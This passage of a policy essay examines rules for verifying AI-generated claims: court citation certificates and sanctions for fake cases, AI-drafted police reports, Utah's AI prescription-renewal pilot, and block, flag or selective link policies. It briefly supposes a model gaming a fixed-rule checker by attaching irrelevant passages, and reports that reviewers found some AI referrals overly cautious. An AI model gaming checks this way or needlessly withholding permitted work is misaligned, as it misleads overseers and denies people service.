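In Ontario, the person who signs a factum (a written argument) certifies that she is satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. The rule presumes that a decision is authentic if it appears on a court's website or on CanLII, a free legal database, so a working link to either is usually enough to establish authenticity. The certificate does not cover whether an authority supports the claim it is cited for. A judge addressed much of that question in *Ko v. Li* (2025), holding that lawyers must read the cases they cite and must not cite a case that stands for the opposite of what they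 claim.

Connecticut and New York have general rules that cover the same conduct. In Connecticut, a lawyer's signature on a document has long certified that there is good ground to support it. New York's professional rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York case in which a court fined a lawyer $5,000 for AI-related misconduct. The court also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for a frivolous appeal.

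Some trial courts also have their own rules. Under Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules*, for example, anyone who files material certifies its accuracy. The rule is short and covers everything, but it doesn't list what an inexperienced filer should check.

### Whether courts need a special rule

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the opposite approach from the Tenth. In November 2023, it proposed that filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. It dropped the proposal in June 2024, reminding lawyers of their existing duties and warning that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

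The Fifth Circuit's later record supports the view that a court can punish these errors without a new rule. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), it sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 for filing unverified AI-generated briefing and not being candid about it. The court in *Park v. Kim* also thought a licensed lawyer needs no special rule to know that her filings must be accurate.

Even the Tenth Circuit had punished fake citations without such a rule. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered a lawyer representing herself against Frontier Airlines to pay the airline's side $1,000 for citing fake cases from ChatGPT. The court relied on its ban on frivolous arguments. Wang's order in *Coomer* also describes a "fundamental duty", established by the Tenth Circuit, to confirm that authorities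 are accurately cited and quoted and support the propositions they are cited for. Rule 46.5 therefore adds little to what lawyers already had to do.

The best argument for the rule is that it lists checks a human must perform. A lawyer who agrees that she must make a reasonable inquiry may still think that asking a chatbot to confirm its own citations is one, and the list makes that mistake harder. A commentary in The National Law Review (2026) supports the rule for this reason but acknowledges that nobody has shown it will improve compliance. The rule presumably wouldn't have stopped Feldman, who ignored direct warnings from a judge. If cases fall in the Tenth Circuit after January 2027, its contribution will be hard to measure, since cases were already falling worldwide.

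An error in the Fifth Circuit's own notice illustrates why citations should be checked for support as well as existence. To remind lawyers of their duties, the court cited Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms for certain bankruptcy appeals. It apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyer discipline, and left out a digit. The law firm King & Spalding included the bankruptcy rule in its analysis of the notice, and another judge repeated the citation. The court has since corrected the error. There is no evidence that AI was involved. A check for fabricated authorities would have missed the error because Rule 6(b)(1)(B) exists, but anyone who read the rule would have seen that it had nothing to do with checking citations.

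### Disagreement about what a case holds

Certifying that a decision supports a claim is harder than certifying that the decision exists, because lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means. Suppose a court let a tenant withhold rent while the lift to her tenth-floor flat was broken. The tenant's lawyer in the heating case reads this decision as covering any fault that makes a home unfit to live in. The landlord's lawyer reads it as covering only tenants who can't reach their homes. If the judge agrees with the landlord, the tenant's lawyer loses the argument, but it would be wrong to punish her for a false certificate.

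Rule 11 protects her because it allows nonfrivolous arguments for extending the law. The Tenth Circuit's September draft had a similar safeguard, since filers would certify only to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. The National Law Review commentary proposes asking whether the lawyer offered a defensible reading and dealt fairly with contrary law.

She can also avoid most of the risk by separating what the decision establishes from what she is arguing. For example, she could write "The court let a tenant withhold rent over a broken lift, and the same reasoning applies to heating". The judge can verify the first half and disagree with the second. If she writes "courts let tenants withhold rent when the heating is broken", she hides the step that the landlord will dispute.

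Some readings of a decision aren't defensible. Competent lawyers might disagree about how far a decision extends, but they should be able to agree on who won. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue* (2026), a man without a lawyer described one decision as having the opposite of its actual outcome, according to The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*.

### People without lawyers

Miller's situation is common. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases it analysed involved people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn found 160 such cases in the database, compared with 114 involving lawyers. Of the 38 British cases Lee counted, 21 involved people representing themselves and 10 involved lawyers.

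Courts often read filings from people without lawyers more generously, but they don't excuse them from checking citations. In *Miller*, Wang struck out the man's objections to a recommendation that she dismiss his claims, and refused to let him file a corrected version. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit dismissed a self-represented woman's appeal because her brief cited 11 fictitious cases. Rule 46.5 will also apply to people without lawyers.

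It is reasonable to ask a tenant without a lawyer to confirm that a case exists, because free services such as CourtListener and Google Scholar hold many American decisions. It is much less reasonable to expect her to judge, as a lawyer would, whether the case supports her claim. She may read the whole decision and still mistake the judge's summary of the landlord's argument for the ruling. If a court dismisses her appeal over that mistake, she may lose her home because she couldn't afford a lawyer.

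But if she cites 11 fake cases, the landlord has to pay someone to look for all of them, and some landlords don't have much money either.

The National Law Review commentary suggests that courts publish examples in plain language and let people correct minor mistakes. Courts could also automatically check that the authorities cited in every filing exist, and return filings that fail with a few days to fix them. This would catch the most common recorded error with little effort, though courts would have to avoid treating a decision as fake just because it is missing from their database.

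Shay Elbaum has proposed that filers attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would make the filer obtain the text and would save the opponent a search. It isn't foolproof, because the lawyers in *Mata* gave the court copies of their fake decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

### Evidence about the facts

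Citation rules cover the law, but a court also has to decide what happened. A judge can look up a court decision in a public database, but not a fact such as how cold a tenant's flat was in January.

Suppose the landlord offers a program's estimate, based on smart meter data, that the flat never fell below 18°C. A link to the meter data would show the program's input, but not whether the program can reliably infer room temperature from gas use. If a human expert gave the estimate, the judge would first apply the *Daubert* standard, considering whether the estimate rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the facts.

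A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend this test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments, so a thermometer reading would probably not have to pass the test. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence approved the proposal in summer 2025, as Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) reports. Public comment closed in February 2026. The proposal still needs approval from other judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

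The rule would stop the landlord from avoiding scrutiny by leaving out the expert. However, it might encourage people to offer a program's output without an expert, and the tenant's lawyer can't cross-examine a program about its assumptions. She would need its test results instead, and someone who can understand them.

Police reports can influence whether prosecutors charge someone and what an officer later remembers in court. Some departments use software that drafts these reports from body-camera audio. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must record who used the AI and which video or audio the program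 used.

Suppose a man says "I didn't push him" in a three-hour recording, but the AI draft has him saying "I did push him", and the officer signs it unchanged. The saved draft lets his lawyer see that the error came from the software. To prove the error, she needs the recording, which the department's records should identify. SB 524 doesn't require a link from each sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it, so she may have to search all three hours to find the statement.

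## When a link should be required before anyone acts

From January 2027, lawyers in the Tenth Circuit will have to verify every authority they cite. Clinicians and benefits caseworkers have no comparable duty for each claim they act on, although a false claim can do as much harm in a clinic or a benefits office as in a court. Someone who wants a general rule could argue for it like this:

1. Anyone who acts on a high-stakes claim should be able to test it.
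2. Fluent AI-generated text carries no other reliable sign that it is true.
3. An evidence link makes a test possible at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore, nobody should act on a high-stakes claim that has no link.

A claim is high-stakes if acting on it when it is false could seriously harm someone's health, income, home or legal position.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known objection to the first premise in 2019, when he argued against a general demand that medical AI be explainable. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks accuracy in rigorous tests matters more than an explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system puts patients at risk.

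In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on this dispute and found no consensus and no trend over time. They treat London as the leading figure on one side and put Floridi on the other. Floridi wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

London's objection is weaker against the first premise than it seems, because an evidence link doesn't have to explain a mechanism. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still open the trials that show it works. A link from the aspirin claim to a guideline lets the clinician read what experts concluded from the research, whether or not anyone understands how aspirin prevents pre-eclampsia. The objection is stronger against requiring a source for every risk score, because a score has no source passage.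 The useful link for a score would open a study that tested the program on similar patients.

Critics also doubt that drugs are a good comparison for AI models. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that a drug's measured effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city. A model that outperformed eye specialists during development could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that openness about development and testing would reveal such limits, and that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data without knowing how the model reached its output. This is a good answer when the training data lack patients like hers, but comparing patients is unlikely to reveal that her clinic's lighting is too dim for the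 model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users of complex tools need to know how those tools can fail. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can ask for both.

The objection is weakest when an institution decides who gets something. *“Just” accuracy?* argues, against London, that fair procedure requires explanations when AI allocates medical resources. Benefit decisions seem similar. A patient takes lithium to feel better, so evidence that it works may be all she needs. But a claimant whose benefit has stopped needs to see the date the agency's software used, because she can't do anything with the fact that the software is 99% accurate.

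### Testing the system instead of the claim

A caseworker can't tell whether a sentence is true just by reading it, but she might know how often the system that wrote it has been right. If her agency had checked thousands of the system's leaving dates and found almost no errors, she would have good reason to trust the next one. The American Bar Association accepts this reasoning for contract summaries from a tool that a lawyer has tested, but not for citations in court filings.

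The necessary amount of testing depends on how rare the errors must be. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3 / p

An agency needs about 300 checks without an error before it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of claims are wrong, and about 3,000 to be as confident that fewer than 0.1% are. The checks have to be accurate, and the claims checked have to resemble the ones staff will act on. If the developer changes the model or the agency changes the documents, the old result may no longer apply.

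Utah is trying a version of this with prescriptions. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI there to process renewals of about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second reviewed the request. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

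In this first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The purpose of the checks will therefore shift from approving each renewal to monitoring how well the system works overall.

The early results don't yet justify that move. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so adding a second physician could only raise it. More importantly, the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a worrying kidney test, the system and both physicians could all wrongly approve the renewal.

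After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but said that firm conclusions would need more time. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme has since added pilots with three more companies and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

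An agency can't tell from test results, even good ones, which people's summaries are wrong. It might reasonably accept that when a date only decides which office handles the file, but it shouldn't when the date decides whether someone gets paid.

Most members of the public have no test results to rely on either. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 reports on Reddit from people who used AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most reports mentioned no check. The paper concludes that these people acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some may have checked without saying so, but the finding supports the second premise, because a model can sound like a lawyer even when it gets the law wrong.

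### Links that reassure without informing

The third premise holds only if people open links and judge them well. Most participants in Ding's study didn't check citations, and the physicians in Chanda's experiment usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong one. A rule that required only a link could make this worse, because developers would have a reason to attach some link to every sentence.

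Defenders of the premise can reply that institutions influence how often people check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still verify AI-generated briefs because the court penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. That is too broad, given the more than 2,000 decisions in Charlotin's database, but penalties probably do make many lawyers more careful. Penalties work less well for a tenant without a lawyer, who may check as carefully as she can and still misread the decision.

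Better software could also reduce the time spent checking. Qian and colleagues argue that designers should build verification into legal AI systems because lawyers spend their time verifying the answers they receive. Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, seem unready to hand that work over to AI. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of them doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

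The premise therefore holds when a link leads to adequate support and a competent person opens it. A link nobody opens doesn't protect the person who acts, though it may help someone investigate a mistake later.

### The cost of not acting

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because refusing to act can also hurt people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this problem where it sets out how much information Doctronic should need before renewing a prescription.

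The alternative to a full health record is a dispensing record, which shows that a patient received a drug but not that the drug still suits her. Her health record could reveal that her kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant or that a hospital doctor told her to stop. The office considered three options:

- Require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's health record or, if she agrees, give her a free telehealth appointment and start a record.
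- Recommend one of these to every patient, and record the reason if she declines.
- Leave the pilot as it is.

The office recommended the second option for three reasons. It expected a strict requirement to add only a little safety, because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most, and a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. It argued that patients would be protected about as well as they are by telehealth companies, pharmacists and busy clinics, which already renew prescriptions without reading a full record. It also valued the data that the pilot would produce, including patients' reasons for declining.

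The office also named lost access as a drawback of the strict option. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and research that associates about 125,000 American deaths a year with people not taking their medication as prescribed.

Comparing Doctronic with other ways of renewing prescriptions has limits, some of which the office acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Doctronic's patients take long-term medication, for which changes in the record matter most. The office relies on the drug list to limit this risk, but later in the same memorandum it proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list and adding safeguards for several others. The safeguards for three drugs that prevent blood clots include having current laboratory results on file before release.

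The result is a soft rule for most renewals and a hard one where a missing test result could be dangerous. This seems better than either rule alone. But some doctors want more protection. Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, and the American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The original conclusion is therefore too strict. A more defensible rule would require someone to check a claim against its source before acting if the claim could change a serious decision. The check could be skipped if good tests show that such claims are reliable enough, or if waiting would probably do more harm than a mistake. When a decision goes against a person, good test results shouldn't be enough to skip the check, because that person also needs to know the reasons and evidence in order to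 challenge them.

### Emergencies, thin evidence, judgement and secrets

A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has no time to read a guideline. For the same reason, FDA keeps software for urgent decisions under device regulation. A hospital can check in advance by approving a protocol, linking each dose to its source and having the system show the protocol's text unchanged. If nobody has checked, it may be possible to limit the action. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, but only for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A benefits agency could make a provisional payment while a caseworker looks for the employer's letter.

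In fields with little research, a link requirement could favour whichever treatment has the most documents supporting it. *Position* argues that guidelines set generic professional standards and don't describe the best treatment for an individual. A clinician treating a rare disease may have only two case reports to go on, and a rule that accepted only guidelines as sources would hide them from her. The system should be able to show her those reports and state that it found no trial.

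Some claims depend on judgement, such as whether a hospital stay was a good reason for applying late. The hospital letter can prove the stay and the regulation can give the test, but a caseworker has to decide whether the reason is good enough. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes labelling every claim as supported, uncertain, unsupported or an extrapolation. These labels would show the caseworker where her judgement is needed. They could also hide weak research, for example if a system labelled the leaving date "uncertain" when the letter that settles it was in the file.

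Readers may not have permission to open a confidential source. Someone who does have permission can check the claim and tell them as much as possible about what the source establishes. But the check itself can expose confidential information. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that case details sent to commercial AI services may lose the protection of attorney–client privilege, and that a lawyer might then have to disclose them. A public defender's office should therefore be cautious about uploading a client's file to an outside service just to verify its citations.

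### Block, flag or require selectively

The strictest policy is to block every claim without a link. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes such a system for high-stakes decisions such as benefit eligibility. A language model drafts a network of claims, rules and evidence. Software with fixed rules then rejects the draft unless each claim has at least one piece of evidence or is labelled an "assumption", which a person must approve. The evidence must come from an authorised type of source. The software also checks for missing steps and direct contradictions, and sends rejected drafts back for repair.

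The proposal would prevent a claim with no evidence from entering the official record unnoticed. Moghaddam offers worked examples but no experiment. The fixed rules check whether a claim has a link, but not whether the source supports it. A model that has to repair a rejected draft could therefore satisfy the rules by attaching an irrelevant passage from an authorised document.

A stricter block that let through only fully supported claims would remove many sound ones. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, it would have removed nearly two-thirds of Claude Opus 5's claims, although a second search found support for most of them. A hospital that wants to block claims should therefore run a second search first.

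Under the second policy, the system shows unlinked claims with a warning. This keeps useful information in view, and a specialist can accept a claim she knows is true. But people who see many warnings may start to ignore them, and the warning doesn't show whether the claim matters.

The third policy requires links only for claims that would change the decision. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in research reviews, has a similar rule. AI may fill in draft data, but a person must confirm critical numbers, such as sample sizes and effect estimates, against the source before using them in the analysis.

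To apply the policy, let D(C) be the decision that follows from a set of claims C, and let C′ be the same set with one claim replaced by a plausible alternative. The claim needs a link if

D(C) ≠ D(C′)

A statement needs a link if changing it would change the decision. For example, the claimant's leaving date needs a link because changing it from 3 March to 31 March would turn the refusal into an award. Whether she lives with her sister or her brother doesn't affect the decision, so that detail doesn't need one. This test fails when a decision has two independent reasons. Suppose the agency refuses a claim because it was late and because the claimant's savings were too high. Correcting either reason alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to need a link, although both could be wrong. Every stated reason for a refusal should therefore need a link too.

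Here is how the three policies would treat the running examples if the system gave no links:

| Case | Block | Flag | Require for claims that change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin in pregnancy | The clinician doesn't see the recommendation and has to search the guideline | She sees it with a warning and may rely on what she already knows | She needs sources for the recommendation, the starting week, the patient's risk factors and any reason against aspirin, but not for a definition of pre-eclampsia |
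| Date of stopping work | The summary leaves the date blank, so the caseworker opens the letter | She sees 3 March with a warning and may use it when she is busy | She can't refuse the claim until she has found the date in the letter |
| Cited court decision | The draft omits the claim about withholding rent | The lawyer sees it with a warning and must still find and read an authority | She needs an authority for the claim, and must verify every other authority she files as well |

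The third policy, with warnings on the remaining claims, seems best for the clinic and the benefits office. It saves little time on a court filing, because a lawyer is responsible for every authority she cites, but it could save more on an internal research note.

Links alone would not fix the benefits case under any of these policies, because the wrong date could be linked to the letter that contradicts it. The rule should therefore require a check of the claim against the linked source.

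### What a rule would have to settle

The details below are proposals, not descriptions of existing law.

An agency or hospital should decide in advance which claims need a check. A benefits agency could list the facts each legal condition depends on, such as the leaving date, the application date and any reason for delay. If caseworkers chose the claims file by file, a busy one could decide that the awkward claims didn't matter. The list should also include a question about what the summary left out, because checking the claims it contains won't reveal that it omitted a hospital letter.

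The passage should be long enough to establish the whole claim and show any condition on it. The lawyer needs the whole text of the court decision, with the link opening at the relevant part.

Software can confirm that the source exists and that any quotation matches it. The person who signs the decision should check the claims on the list, unless she lacks the training. A caseworker, for example, may need a medical adviser to interpret a specialist's letter. When a member of the public relies on a tool from a court or an agency, that institution should do as much of the checking as possible.

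If nobody can find support for a claim, the next step should depend on who would suffer from a mistake. A lawyer should remove the claim or find another authority. A clinician can search the guideline or ask a colleague. A benefits agency should ask the claimant for the missing document and explain why it matters, rather than treat its absence as proof against her, as Robodebt did with people who didn't reply. If the unsupported claim would help her and the payment is small, the agency could pay it while it checks.

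### A record for each checked claim

Logs under the EU AI Act don't have to show where a particular claim came from, so an agency would need a separate record. Moghaddam wants it to identify the model, the version of its instructions, the documents it retrieved and any human edits. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* adds the claim's text, its status and the location of its evidence. For the refused claim, a record that combines these ideas might look like this:

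| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Her last day at work was 3 March |
| Source and version | Letter from the bakery, original scan |
| Passage | Second paragraph, which gives 31 March |
| System | Model version, instruction version and list of documents retrieved |
| Checker and time | Caseworker 27, 24 June, 10:50 |
| Result | Contradicted by the source |
| Correction | Date changed to 31 March, deadline recalculated, refusal withdrawn |

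The list of retrieved documents should include those the system didn't cite, because Faizan and Alharthi note that uncited passages can shape an answer. The correction should leave the original claim visible. If the agency overwrote 3 March, nobody could count how often the system misread dates or find other claimants with the same problem.

Staff can't spend long on each record. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 files a day and checks five claims in each. If each record takes 30 seconds, she spends 100 minutes a day on records. If software fills in everything except the result and the correction, and she can enter those in ten seconds, she spends about 33 minutes.

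The records also create privacy risks. Copying a passage from a medical report gives the agency a second copy of sensitive information to protect, and may let more staff read it. Recording only where the passage appears in the case file would be safer, as long as nobody deletes or replaces the file. An agency could also store a hash, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly change if the text does. A hash conceals a long passage fairly well, but someone could recover a date from its hash by trying every day of the year.

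Under the GDPR, organisations may not keep identifiable personal data longer than they need it. For a benefit decision, a sensible period would run until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal has ended. The agency could then delete the personal details and keep only the type of claim, the system version and the result, which are enough to track error rates.

Managers also should not use records that name the checker to rank staff by speed, because that would give caseworkers a reason to mark claims as supported without reading the source. The records would look complete, and the agency would discover the problem only if someone else rechecked a sample of the letters.
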